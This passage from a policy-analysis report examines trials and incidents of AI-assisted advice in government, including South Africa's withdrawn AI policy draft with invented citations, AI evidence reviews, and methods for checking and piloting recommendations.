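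### Clinicians who did not take the advice

One might expect professionals to choose better among an AI's suggestions than new business owners do. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a test of this, run in 16 Kenyan clinics between April and July 2025. The clinics rely on clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often work without a senior doctor to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 52 officers to receive an AI tool that checked their notes during each visit and 51 to work without it. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients.

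The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Michigan Public (2026), which interviewed one of the officers. She had heard a whoosh in a baby's chest and credited the tool with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist confirmed. She said that on any other day the child "would have just gone home".

Experts who reviewed the records of 2,000 visits rated the officers' decisions better when the officers had the AI tool. The odds that the experts approved of the treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool, and the result for diagnoses was similar.

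The patients' health did not clearly improve. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose officer had the AI and 2.0% of the others. The two groups of officers were unevenly spread across the clinics, and adjusting for this gave an estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. About 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without the AI, so even very good advice had few failures to prevent.

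Bad advice does not seem to be the main problem. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the tool showed a red alert, its most serious warning. They judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Yet the officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officers' decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases. An officer may occasionally have known something that was not in the notes, such as that a patient could not pay for a test, but that is unlikely to explain so many cases.

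The clinical officers often ignored sound advice, whereas the weaker businesses in the other Kenyan trial seem to have acted on advice they should have rejected. Both problems arise after the AI has written its answer, so a reviewer who sees only the answer will miss them. The clinic trial also gives some support for checking outcomes separately from quality, because an expert's approval of a treatment plan was not enough to show that it would make a measurable difference. Expert approval was similarly insufficient for the research ideas that lost their lead once people carried them out.

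People may also like AI advice without acting on it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), researchers entered participants in a lottery for a £97 prize and asked how much they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human advice, but neither changed how much they chose to give. Each group had at most 150 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. An agency should therefore not treat staff satisfaction with a new AI adviser as evidence that it has changed their decisions.

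### Messages designed from local results

The Kenyan business assistant gave advice without data on how similar advice had turned out for the businesses in the trial. An AI system that designed text messages for patients had much more information to draw on. *Beyond One-shot* (Luo, Agarwal and Gao, 2026) reports two experiments on a prescription notification service, covering 693,139 patient visits.

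| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the new messages | Behavioural experts working with a chatbot | An AI system that had analysed the first experiment |
| Number of new messages | 13 | 17 |
| Patient visits | 444,691 | 248,448 |

The best AI-designed message got 69.8% of patients to click on its link, 6.5 percentage points more than the baseline. Luo and colleagues conclude that the AI system designed better messages than the experts working with a chatbot.

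*PAME-AI* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the project, explains how the system worked. It used several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 with different jobs. Some checked the data, and others calculated which messages had drawn more clicks and from which kinds of patient. Another group tested general claims, such as that personalised reminders work better than generic ones. The last group used the claims that held up to write new messages. According to the 2025 paper, people reviewed the system's questions, checked its hypotheses and contributed their own expertise, although the 2026 paper describes the process as autonomous. The team also dropped three of the AI's original 20 messages before the second experiment.

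The AI's 6.5-point lead is over the baseline, which is a lower standard than the experts' best work. The team retested three of the most successful earlier messages alongside the AI's new ones. This is fairer than comparing click rates across the two experiments, because patients and seasons can change between them. Since those three messages did well the first time, the AI's lead over them is probably smaller than 6.5 points.

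Picking the best of many messages also overstates how well it works a little, because chance has usually helped raise the winner's result. In the 2025 paper, which covered 74,908 visits, the best message scored 7.5 points above the baseline. If the visits in the full experiment were split evenly among 20 messages, each message went to about 12,400 patients, and chance would typically add less than one point to the winner's click rate. Most of the improvement over the baseline is therefore likely to be real.

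The AI may not deserve all the credit for the improvement. It had data on 444,691 visits that the experts who wrote the first messages lacked, and a team of experts with the same data might have improved just as much. Luo and colleagues think the value came from the data, because leading LLMs that had not seen the first experiment failed to predict which messages would succeed. GPT-6 Astra did much better at forecasting economics trials, but the differences between two versions of a text message are usually small, which makes the better one harder to predict.

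The first experiment also showed that some general theories of behaviour did not hold in every medical context. This was detectable because the data came from the same service, with the same kinds of patient and the same way of sending texts. In terms of the transport formula, the designers had little need to guess how the new setting differed from the old one.

The comparison with the business trial seems to favor revising designs against local results over giving general advice that each recipient has to adapt, but the two projects also differed in the model, the task and the outcome. Clicking a link takes a second, and it matters only if it leads people to collect their medicine and take it. A direct test would be to give some shop owners the usual assistant and others an assistant that had been given the results from similar shops that tried each suggestion.

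### How far this applies to public institutions

A cafe owner who likes an AI's suggestion can try it that afternoon and drop it a week later. A ministry usually needs other people's agreement first. It may have to find money in a budget already fixed by law, negotiate with a union and get a vote in the legislature. Political scientists call each stage where someone can block a decision a veto point. If a plan has to pass six veto points, with an independent 90% chance at each, it has only a 53% chance of passing them all. The plan may also change along the way, as Kenya's contract-teacher programme did.

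Veto points can also stop bad advice. Nobody had to approve the price cuts that may have hurt the weaker Kenyan businesses. A budget office might have asked how many extra sales a discount needed to bring in, and a public hearing in Kingsland might have revealed that the city had no heavy industrial zone. Public institutions act on fewer suggestions than businesses do and have more chances to catch a bad one, but a bad policy that gets through is harder to reverse. The business trial therefore cannot show whether AI advice would do more or less harm in a government.

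Businesses also have a simpler goal than a homelessness agency does. Otis and colleagues could combine revenue and profit into one number, but the agency has to weigh safety against independence, and its staff may disagree about which matters more. Without an agreed measure of success, it is unclear what an AI system should improve.

The trial closest to ordinary government took place in Senegal's tax authority, although it used a transparent scoring algorithm instead of an LLM. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues), inspectors chose half of the year's tax audits and the algorithm chose the other half. Officials were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out an audit if the algorithm had chosen it. The algorithm's audits also detected 47% less tax evasion than the inspectors' and were less cost-effective. They did not reduce corruption, although that is one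 reason people give for taking such choices away from officials.

Bachas and colleagues attribute the results to the inspectors' expertise, the difficulty of the task and the limits of the data, rather than to the inspectors' resistance. They estimate that a machine-learning algorithm would have found only moderately more evasion. An inspector may know about a firm's second warehouse long before the warehouse appears in a tax return. A current LLM could read documents that the scoring formula could not use, but it would also lack information about the warehouse.

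Public bodies can copy the messaging experiment more easily, because many already send letters and texts to thousands of people. To do so, they also need an outcome they can measure quickly. *Behavioural Effects of Agentic Messaging* (2025) describes a trial during a national tax filing season in which a financial service split 6.4 million users between its usual messages and ones managed by AI. Within that season, the service could count who unsubscribed and see when people filed their returns.

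Few cities can test on that scale. Suppose the invented city with the attendance problem has 20,000 pupils, and 12% of them miss more than a tenth of the year. If it tried 20 messages, each would go to the families of 1,000 pupils, and the trial could reliably detect a difference between two messages only if it was at least about 4 percentage points. With two messages and 10,000 pupils in each group, it could detect a difference of about 1.3 points. The city would do better to have an AI suggest many messages, ask parents and teachers to narrow them down to two, and test those.

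The city would still have to wait a year for the full result. Better wording would also not help parents who leave for work before their children wake up. To help them, the city might need a breakfast club or an earlier school bus, which would mean hiring staff, agreeing their hours with a union and finding money in next year's budget. It could try the club in a few schools first, but it could not produce 17 versions and keep the one that worked best.

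## What governments' own use of AI has shown

The best-known mistakes governments have made with AI so far are false references in official documents. Outsiders found them by looking up the sources, long before anyone could have measured whether the policies worked. Governments have also tested whether AI can help their researchers review evidence, and American agencies now use it to sort public comments on proposed rules.

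### South Africa's draft AI policy

South Africa's communications department began work on a national AI policy in 2024. Cabinet approved a draft on 25 March 2026, and the department published it on 10 April for two months of public comment, according to *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), a report by the government news agency SAnews. The 86-page draft included plans for an AI ethics board, an AI safety institute and an insurance fund to compensate people harmed by AI. UCT Libraries' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026) quotes the department as calling the draft "a point of departure".

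On 24 April the organisation Article One wrote to the minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft. The next day the news site News24 published its own check of the 67 references, *Govt's draft AI policy cites fictitious references experts believe are AI hallucinations* (2026), which identifies at least six as invented. One was in an "AI Policy Journal" that does not seem to exist. Others gave volume and page numbers for articles in real journals. The managing editors of two of those journals confirmed that their journals had never published the articles, and the editor of a third could not find the one attributed to it.

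The department first called these "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the policy's substance. On 26 April Malatsi withdrew the draft and said the failure was "not a mere technical issue". His "most plausible explanation", quoted in Reuters' *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them.

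On 26 May, a parliamentary committee questioned the department. According to Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, the department's director-general said two officials had admitted using ChatGPT to edit the document without telling anyone. The department had suspended both. The director-general also traced the references to a Chilean document that officials had translated from Spanish, but would not confirm that the false ones came from it.

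It would be surprising if the invented references came from the Chilean text, because four of the five that News24 printed have "South Africa" in the title and the fifth has "Africa". A chatbot could have produced them while adapting that text, but nobody has shown that this happened. The officials admitted using ChatGPT, and it probably invented the references, but that is still an inference.

According to The Next Web, the draft had by then been through civil servants, consultations with specialists and a ministerial review, all before Cabinet approved it. Schutters (2026) reports in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* that Malatsi later described the feedback to the department as "very, very robust" from the first draft onwards. But the minister admitted that this feedback did not extend to the sources, according to Whitehead (2026) in *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. At five minutes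 each, one person could have looked up all 67 sources in less than six hours.

MPs doubted that two officials alone were to blame, and Malatsi accepted that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge". Cabinet approved the withdrawal on 5 June, according to SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026). Seven unpaid experts are now advising on a new draft, which the department will still write itself.

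In May the department planned to publish the new draft for comment in January 2027. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reports that by October the department was aiming only to get the draft to Cabinet by March, with public comment after that. In November officials told the parliamentary committee that they had no mandate to brief it on the redraft, according to *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026). The public will therefore wait about a year longer for a draft it can comment on.

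### The policy itself was never tried

*Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy* (Mzekandaba, 2026) says Malatsi told the committee that much of the policy's substance "had not been widely contested" before News24's report. But the draft had been public for only two of the planned nine weeks, so the lack of objections is weak evidence that the plans were sound.

Even if every reference had been genuine, a lack of expertise in government could have undermined the new ethics board, safety institute and insurance fund. At the hearing, MPs asked whether bringing in outside experts meant that the government lacked the capability to lead policy in such a fast-moving field. "The truth of the matter is we don't," Malatsi said, meaning that the government did not have that capability.

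South Africa's failure was therefore the use of false facts, one of the three kinds of failure. It doesn't show that a sound recommendation failed in a new setting, because the government never carried out the policy. The department may have been right that the false references did not affect the policy's substance, but then it is unclear what evidence the substance rested on.

The experts have been instructed to judge whether the policy's positions are sound, recommend removing any that aren't, and suggest real publications to replace the invented ones. They should judge the positions first, because someone who starts with a position and looks for a paper that supports it will usually find one. The new reference list could then be entirely genuine without making the policy any better.

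### Similar cases in Australia, Canada and the United States

*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five cases in which suspected AI errors embarrassed governments. The evidence that AI was responsible is stronger in some cases than in others.

In 2025 the consultancy Deloitte reviewed the system that Australia's employment department uses to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works that do not exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte agreed to refund part of its fee and issued a corrected version. In it, Deloitte disclosed that its team had used GPT-4o but did not say that AI had produced the errors, so that link is an inference. The department said the recommendations had not changed.

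Journalists found citation problems in two plans for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador in the same year. The province's long-term education plan cited at least 15 sources that they could not trace. One was a film that a university's style guide had invented as an example citation. An LLM could easily have picked this up from its training text, but a careless person could also have copied it, and nobody has proved which happened. The other plan, written by Deloitte for the province's health workforce, contained false citations. Deloitte said it had used AI to support a small number of citations but not to write the plan, and it stood by its recommendations.

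The American case is a May 2025 report on children's health by the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) commission. The news site NOTUS found that seven of the report's cited sources did not seem to exist. The Washington Post then found that some web addresses in the references contained a marker that OpenAI's software leaves. The marker is strong evidence that somebody used ChatGPT to find sources, but the White House did not confirm this and blamed the errors on "formatting issues".

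In these cases, fact-checking was weak both in government offices and at a large firm paid for its expertise. Each time, outsiders found the errors using methods that the people who approved the documents could also have used. As in South Africa, critics objected to the sources, and nobody had measured what the recommendations achieved.

### Two trials of AI evidence reviews

Governments have also tested AI on reviews that summarise research for officials. *AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparison that BIT, the former nudge unit, ran with two British government departments in early 2024. Two junior researchers separately reviewed the evidence on how the spread of new technology affects growth and productivity in the UK. One worked without AI, while the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two AI tools that search for academic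 papers.

| Hours spent | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for studies | 23 | 16 |
| Selecting studies | 10 | 14 |
| Analysing them | 34 | 15 |
| Writing up the findings | 32.5 | 18.5 |
| Revising the draft | 18.25 | 27 |
| Total | 117.75 | 90.5 |

The researcher who used AI finished a first draft in 36 fewer hours, but the departments thought it was weaker than the one written without AI. Revising it took about nine hours longer, so the overall time saving was 23%. Reviewers found the AI-assisted text repetitive, and one compared it to an undergraduate essay. The text also tended to summarise studies one by one without connecting them.

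BIT judged the finished reviews to be of similar quality, but only four of the 38 studies the two researchers cited appeared in both. Egan and colleagues attribute this partly to the search tools and partly to the researchers' judgement about what was relevant. Claude also made some mistakes. For example, it wrongly reported that one study did not cover the UK, because the UK was mentioned only in a footnote.

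The AI-assisted review used more local evidence. Half of its 22 studies focused on the UK, compared with a fifth of the 20 in the other review. But eight of the AI-assisted review's studies were published before 2010, compared with one in the other review.

The researcher without AI drew conclusions that were more specific to Britain. For example, the researcher noted that few firms had joined Help to Grow: Management, a government training scheme, and suggested testing ways to attract more. One of the AI-assisted conclusions was that manufacturers should adopt robotics, advice that could apply in almost any country.

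The two reviews could support different policies even where Egan and colleagues counted them as similar. For example, both discussed the cost of new technology. One found that large firms could afford it more easily, which might justify subsidies for small ones. The other found that new technology can lower costs for small firms, which weakens the case for subsidies. Because only one researcher used each method, it is impossible to tell how many of these differences were due to AI. Egan and colleagues still want human experts to draw the "localised conclusions" that take account of a government's political and practical constraints.

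*Exploring the utility of artificial intelligence (AI) research tools* (Avis, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a later pilot that involved more people but measured less. Ten researchers who write rapid reviews for Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, under a programme called K4DD, used AI tools on 19 pieces of work between October 2024 and April 2025. Most were reviews that a researcher had six days to write.

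The researchers wrote comments on each tool's performance, and the team classified them as positive, mixed or negative. Nobody timed the work or compared it with similar reviews written without AI.

| | Positive | Mixed | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 44% | 50% | 6% |
| Credibility of results | 50% | 28% | 22% |
| Ease of checking sources | 33% | 44% | 22% |
| Relevance to the question | 22% | 56% | 22% |
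| Overall quality | 22% | 50% | 28% |

The researchers liked the tools' speed better than their quality. They found the tools most useful for exploring a topic and clarifying the question, and less useful for writing or for judging how good a source was. K4DD's *AI and Rapid Evidence Reviews* (2026) adds that the tools contributed little to complex questions, which are common in foreign policy. By the end, half the researchers were still neutral about AI, though three of the ten had become "careful optimists".

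Both trials tested tools that are now old. Avis and colleagues cite two researchers who found in 2023 that two-thirds of the papers ChatGPT suggested did not exist, and who advised against using it for research. Two years later, the two researchers repeated the test with ChatGPT's Deep Research tool and strongly recommended it. A current system would probably save more time than the one BIT's researcher used, and make fewer mistakes.

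Neither trial followed a review through to a decision or measured whether the resulting policy worked. The time saved could help policies work, depending on how an office uses it. BIT's researcher saved about 27 hours, enough to phone several clinics or schools and ask what would stop a programme from working there.

### Public comments on American rules

US law requires federal agencies to explain their decisions. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish a proposal, invite comments, consider them and give reasons for the final version. Courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important problem or failed to answer a significant comment.

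Some proposed rules attract huge numbers of comments, and agencies have begun to use AI to sort them. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) summarises an August 2026 Bloomberg report. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a rule. The Department of Transportation, whose staff had earlier watched Gemini draft a regulation, uses AI agents to sort comments by subject and tone. Former federal officials warned that courts might overturn rules made with the help of AI, because agencies must show reasoned decision-making and usually cannot explain how an AI system reached its conclusions.

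This worry seems strongest where the AI decides something. Officials can't fully explain how their own minds work either, and a court mainly examines the reasons an agency publishes. An official who reads the comments and writes those reasons could probably defend a rule even if software had sorted the comments first. The rule would be much harder to defend if an LLM also wrote the reasons, or if nobody read the comments the software had marked as unimportant.

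Counting supporters and opponents is also a poor guide to which comments need an answer. In 2024 the Supreme Court suspended a federal plan to reduce air pollution that drifts across state borders. The Environmental Protection Agency had designed the plan for 23 states, and the court held that it had probably not explained well enough why the same requirements would make sense if some states dropped out. The case came under the Clean Air Act, which imposes a similar duty. Four of the nine justices dissented, partly because they doubted that anyone had raised the point clearly. Software that labelled a comment raising this point "opposed" would record the commenter's position correctly but omit the question of whether the plan would still work with fewer states.

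Britain's science and technology department, DSIT, tested software called Consult on responses to a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, with officials reviewing how it sorted them. It achieved an F1 score of 0.76, which combines the share of the tool's labels that were right and the share of the right labels that it found. If both shares were 76%, about a quarter of the labels it applied were wrong, and it missed about a quarter of the right ones.

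An average like this can hide the errors that matter most. Suppose 10,000 people comment on a rule and ten of them describe a local problem that nobody else mentions. A tool could misfile all ten and still be right about 99.9% of the comments. An agency can reduce this risk by having staff read a random sample and by asking the AI to look for unusual objections, which it may do better than tired officials.

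### Why false references dominate the record

Looking up a reference takes minutes and gives a fairly definite answer, but it can take years to find out that a policy does not suit a place. The World Bank agreed to fund the Bangladesh nutrition project in 1995 and published its evaluations in 2005. Most policies never get an evaluation that thorough.

By the time a policy disappoints, it is also hard to tell where the idea came from. The minister may have left, and other things will have changed, as the price of rice did in Bangladesh. An invented article attributed to a real journal is a clue that somebody used AI, but a school programme designed without considering parents' early shifts could have been proposed by either an LLM or a consultant.

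A hypothetical example shows how much this can distort the record. Suppose governments publish 1,000 AI-assisted reports, of which 20 contain false references and 200 recommend something that will not work locally. If outsiders discover half of the reports with false references and 1% of those with unsuitable recommendations, the public will hear about ten and two, respectively. Unsuitable recommendations will then seem to be one-fifth as common as false references, when they are actually ten times as common.

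Successes are also hard to see. An AI-assisted report whose references are all genuine is unlikely to make the news, and officials who used an LLM to design a good policy may not mention it. The published cases therefore can't show how often AI-assisted advice fails, or whether it fails more often than advice from people.

Kingsland's data centre ordinance is a partial exception. Its poor fit became public within months because anyone could compare it with the city's zoning code, and the city had released its ChatGPT history. Many local conditions are harder to look up. For example, a reporter would have struggled to learn from public documents that Kenya's education ministry was paying its contract teachers three months late.

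As LLMs get better at finding and checking sources, false references should become rarer. Newspapers would then have fewer failures to report, even if just as many recommendations did not suit the places that adopted them.

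## What evidence to ask for before acting

Looking up references is the easiest way to check a policy recommendation, but it does not show whether the policy will suit the place that adopts it. An overseer, the person or body that decides whether to act on a recommendation and answers for the result, also needs other evidence. Collecting it can take anywhere from an afternoon to a year, so it makes sense to start with the quick checks, which may rule out a proposal before anyone begins the slow ones.

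### What published guidance asks for

Fourie and colleagues published the CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency) in July 2026 for policymakers who use LLMs. Officials should decide what to use an LLM for and stay able to do the work without it. They should treat its output as unverified until somebody has compared it with the original sources and tested it against expert judgement. A named person should answer for each decision the LLM contributes to. Officials should also ask whom the model has probably under-represented, and look elsewhere for what is missing.

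Transparency means stating where and how officials used the LLM, in more detail if it contributed to the substance than if it only corrected grammar. Fourie and colleagues argue for disclosure because people need to understand how officials drafted a policy before they can accept it as legitimate. They don't consider hiding an LLM's role plagiarism, because there is no other author to steal from. The five principles concern the responsible use of LLMs, so an office could follow them all and still adopt a policy that its staff cannot deliver.

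Newfoundland and Labrador now requires bidders for government contracts to declare every intended use of AI. The Independent's *Province updated public procurement process days after Deloitte AI scandal exposed* reports that the province changed its contract templates on 2 December 2025, ten days after the news site revealed false citations in Deloitte's health workforce plan. New tender forms followed in January. The province can assess the risks, tell a supplier to switch AI features off, and audit how the supplier uses AI.

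The Government of Newfoundland and Labrador's general policy, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), already covered consultants and vendors as well as employees. But Deloitte's 2023 contract had no terms on AI, according to The Canadian Press. The province paid about C$1.6 million for the plan. In March 2026, Ontario, Manitoba and British Columbia still had no AI provisions in their procurement documents.

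A duty on contractors covers only some of the risk. The people who wrote the province's education plan, which also contained false citations, said the errors probably appeared after they had handed their draft to the government. The labelling experiment by Gallegos and colleagues suggests that disclosure alone does little to make readers more careful. Tom Cooper, a business professor at Memorial University, suggested to The Canadian Press that governments should expect better reports, with more interviews and clearer methods, because AI saves contractors time and money. More interviews would help supply the local knowledge that an LLM is most likely to lack.

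Britain has fuller guidance on judging the policy itself. The UK government's *The Green Book* (2026) covers appraisal, which means comparing options before a decision, and UK departments must follow it for significant spending. It asks officials to explain how a proposal will produce its result, state their assumptions, and give a range as well as a single estimate. The UK government's *Magenta Book* (2026) covers evaluation. It recommends deciding, before a policy starts, how to measure its results. It also tells evaluators who use AI to check that sources exist and to disclose which model and version they used.

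### Seven kinds of evidence

This list combines the published guidance with lessons from failed policies. It is not an official checklist. The costs are rough estimates, and the last column names the guidance closest to each item.

| What to ask for | Cost | Failure it can reveal | Closest guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources that a named person has checked | Hours | Invented references and misreported findings | Fourie and colleagues |
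| The mechanism, with each support factor marked present, absent or unknown here | A day | A true finding applied in the wrong place | Green Book, on stating assumptions |
| Local data on the unknown factors | Days or weeks | A missing support factor | Green Book, on research to reduce uncertainty |
| A forecast with a range, recorded in advance | Hours, once the data are in | An inflated promise | Green Book, on ranges |
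| Objections from staff and the people affected | Weeks | A plan that staff cannot deliver or the public will not accept | Magenta Book, on involving both in design |
| A pilot run by the ordinary implementer | Months or longer | A programme that works only under special conditions | Magenta Book, on pilots |
| Monitoring, with a stopping rule set beforehand | Years | A policy that goes wrong after launch | Magenta Book, on monitoring |

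Checking a source includes checking that it supports the claim. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) suggest judging what companies say about their AI systems by asking what is claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. For example, a high score on 448 multiple-choice science questions is good evidence that a model can answer such questions, but poor evidence that it can reason in general.

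The same questions apply to policy memos. The study behind the invented city's attendance memo is real, but it tested text messages in another city. The Magenta Book also warns that AI tools may miss publications behind paywalls without alerting the user, so a memo can cite only real studies and still give a lopsided picture.

The next item is a list of what the programme needs in order to work. For the attendance memo, it might look like this:

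| What the programme needs | Status here | How the office knows |
|---|---|---|
| Parents underestimate their children's absences | Unknown | Nobody has asked them |
| Parents are at home when children leave for school | Unknown | Nobody has asked them |
| The district has working phone numbers | Unknown | Nobody has sent a test message |
| The district records absences promptly | Absent | The district says its records run two weeks late |
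| Parents trust messages from the district | Absent | Many complained after last year's threats of fines |
| Somebody has the job of sending the texts | Present | The district has named the person |

An LLM can draft the first column in a minute, but people should fill in the other two. An entry of "absent" doesn't have to end the discussion, since the district could update its records faster or send the texts from a new number.

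A policy that depends on a long list of steps deserves suspicion. In VoxDev's *Scaling policy ideas in developing countries* (2025), the economist John List breaks one programme of home visits to parents into five steps. The visits have to change what parents believe about their children's development. The parents then need the resources to act on that belief, have to know how to act on it, and have to do so. Finally, the child has to benefit before the study ends. List recommends putting more trust in policies that work through fewer steps.

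Local data can then replace the unknowns, starting with the one most likely to make the plan fail. The transport formula requires the same figures. They rarely have to be precise. Surveying a random sample of 100 parents would estimate the share who are home in the morning to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to tell 80% from 20%.

A forecast takes little time, but it should be made after the local data are collected so that it can use them. The memo might predict that texts sent by the school district will cut serious absence from 12% to between 8% and 11% by next June. Writing this down beforehand stops people from redefining success later. In Vivalt's study, GPT-6 Astra's ranges contained the actual result about as often as they were meant to, but that study was about researchers' trials. The Green Book recommends that public bodies adjust new forecasts by how far their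 own past ones missed, since officials tend to underestimate costs and delays and overestimate benefits.

Staff often know about problems that no document mentions, as Kingsland's water superintendent did about the registration fee. An overseer can ask the people who would do the work to imagine that the policy has failed and explain why, then require a written answer to each objection. The people the policy would affect should be asked too. Some of them will be protecting their own interests, but they can still be right about what will happen. Kenya's teachers' union wanted permanent jobs for its members, and the ministry would have done well to consider that before hiring 18,000 people on fixed-term contracts.

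### Piloting the policy under ordinary conditions

A pilot's good results may not carry over to the full programme if the pilot had better staff and closer supervision. In *Will It Scale?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Omar Al-Ubaydli and List call such a trial an A/B test because it compares no programme (option A) with the programme under limited and usually ideal conditions (option B). They want researchers to add an "option C", the programme with the staff, participants and budget it would have at full size.

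When List and colleagues opened a preschool in Chicago Heights, they recruited the kind of teachers who would normally take a job in such a district. They could have hired only outstanding teachers, but thousands of schools could never do the same. A few of the teachers they recruited were outstanding, and the researchers could see whether the curriculum also worked for the others.

Two American companies, Opower and Honeywell, introduced a smart thermostat that was supposed to save energy by adjusting the temperature when people were out. Most customers undid the energy-saving settings, and the expected savings did not appear. A trial using the settings customers actually chose would have revealed this before the launch.

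Al-Ubaydli and List give five reasons why a programme's effect may shrink as it grows:

- The original result was a fluke.
- The people in the trial were unusually receptive. Those who sign up early for an energy-saving scheme, for instance, tend to care more about saving energy.
- The conditions were unusual, as they would have been with handpicked teachers.
- The programme affects other people. In a small trial in Seattle, Uber customers with a $5 coupon took more rides. When Uber gave coupons to many more people, there were too few drivers, so fares and waiting times rose and demand fell.
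- Costs rise with size. A few Saudi schools could teach Chinese with teachers who already live there, but a nationwide programme would probably have to pay teachers to move to the country.

The Kenyan contract-teacher trial had the same structure, with World Vision's schools as option B and the ministry's as option C. Without the ministry's schools, the trial would have looked like a success, and the government would have had another reason to expand the programme.

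Even with that design, the trial captured the union dispute only because the government launched its national programme while the trial was running. An overseer should therefore ask separately what will change because of the policy's size.

*The Economics of Scaling Early Childhood Programs* (List, 2026) turns the argument into an economic model in which policymakers who assume that a pilot's results will carry over overestimate the benefits at scale. The model shows how this error can arise, but not how large it usually is. A University of Chicago brief about the paper, published under the same title (BFI, 2026), says that without a fair amount of luck, research that ignores option C is "doomed to policy irrelevance". That is too strong, because some results do carry over. A reworded letter, for example, tends to keep its effect when the same agency sends it to more people.

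Option C costs more money because it tests more conditions. Al-Ubaydli and List worry that officials will give expensive trials to famous professors at elite universities, whose names offer the officials some protection if the trial fails.

Somebody also has to think of the conditions worth testing. Fatchen, List and Pagnotta (2025), in *Using AI to Generate Option C Scaling Ideas*, use AI to do this, with early education as their case study. The task suits an LLM, which can suggest twenty possible problems at almost no cost. But few pilots can test twenty conditions, so people who run preschools would still need to say which problems are likely. Researchers could check the AI's judgement by giving it the original plans of programmes that governments later expanded and seeing whether the problems it ranked highest were the ones that occurred. This check would work only if the AI had no prior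 information about the results.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

A policy that passes its pilot can still go wrong later, so it is worth asking for a stopping rule that names a measure, a threshold, a date and the person who will act. The invented city might pause its programme if, by the end of October, fewer than 80% of texts reach a parent within two days of an absence. It might end the programme if, by June, serious absence in participating schools is not at least one percentage point lower than in schools still waiting to join.

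The second rule works only if the two groups of schools are comparable, so the city should draw lots to decide which schools start first. Without a comparison, monitoring can mislead, as it did in the Bangladesh nutrition project.

Setting the rule beforehand makes officials less likely to continue a failing programme because they have already spent money on it, or to abandon a sound one after a single bad year. The rule does not have to be automatic, but an official who wants to ignore it should have to explain why in writing.

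### When a pilot is worth the cost

The following example, with invented numbers, shows how to decide whether to pay for a pilot. A programme costs $100 million. If it works here, it produces $180 million in benefits, a net gain of $80 million. If it doesn't, it produces nothing. The overseer thinks the two outcomes are equally likely.

Acting at once loses $10 million on average (0.5 × 180 − 100 = −10). To break even, the programme needs a 56% probability of success (100/180). The Green Book calls such a figure a switching value, and recommends that officials calculate switching values for their preferred option.

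Suppose a pilot costs $5 million. Its result is positive for 80% of programmes that would work and 20% of those that would not. The government goes ahead only if the result is positive.

| | Programme would work | Programme would not work |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot approves it | 40% chance, gain of 80 | 10% chance, loss of 100 |
| Pilot rejects it | 10% chance, no gain or loss | 40% chance, no gain or loss |

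The expected gain is 0.4 × 80 − 0.1 × 100 − 5 = 17, or $17 million. A programme that passes the pilot has an 80% chance of working, because 40 of every 50 approvals are correct. The pilot is valuable even though its result is wrong one time in five.

Delay and a poorer pilot both reduce the gain:

| What changes | Expected gain with a pilot ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17 |
| The pilot delays the programme by a year, at the Green Book's standard discount rate of 3.5% | 16.3 |
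| Waiting also loses a tenth of the benefits for good (no discounting) | 9.8 |
| The pilot approves 60% of working programmes and 40% of failing ones | −1 |
| The pilot approves 80% of working programmes and 60% of failing ones | −3 |

The discount rate, which reflects people's preference for receiving benefits sooner, makes little difference over one year. Benefits permanently lost by waiting matter much more. At even odds, the pilot is better than doing nothing as long as waiting destroys less than $42.5 million of the benefits, nearly a quarter of the total.

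The last row shows what might happen if a charity ran the pilot for a programme that a ministry would later deliver. Good programmes would still pass, but so would many that work only under the charity. The pilot would cost $5 million, and a pass would raise the chance of success from 50% to 57%, barely above the break-even point.

The decision also depends on the programme's estimated chance of success before the pilot. With the original pilot and no delay, the best choice is to drop the programme if that chance is below about 30%, run the pilot if it is between 30% and 78%, and act at once if it is higher. If waiting loses a tenth of the benefits, the pilot is best only between 36% and 68%. The cheap checks should therefore come first. If a phone call to the school district lowers the estimate to 20%, the city can drop the programme without paying for a pilot.

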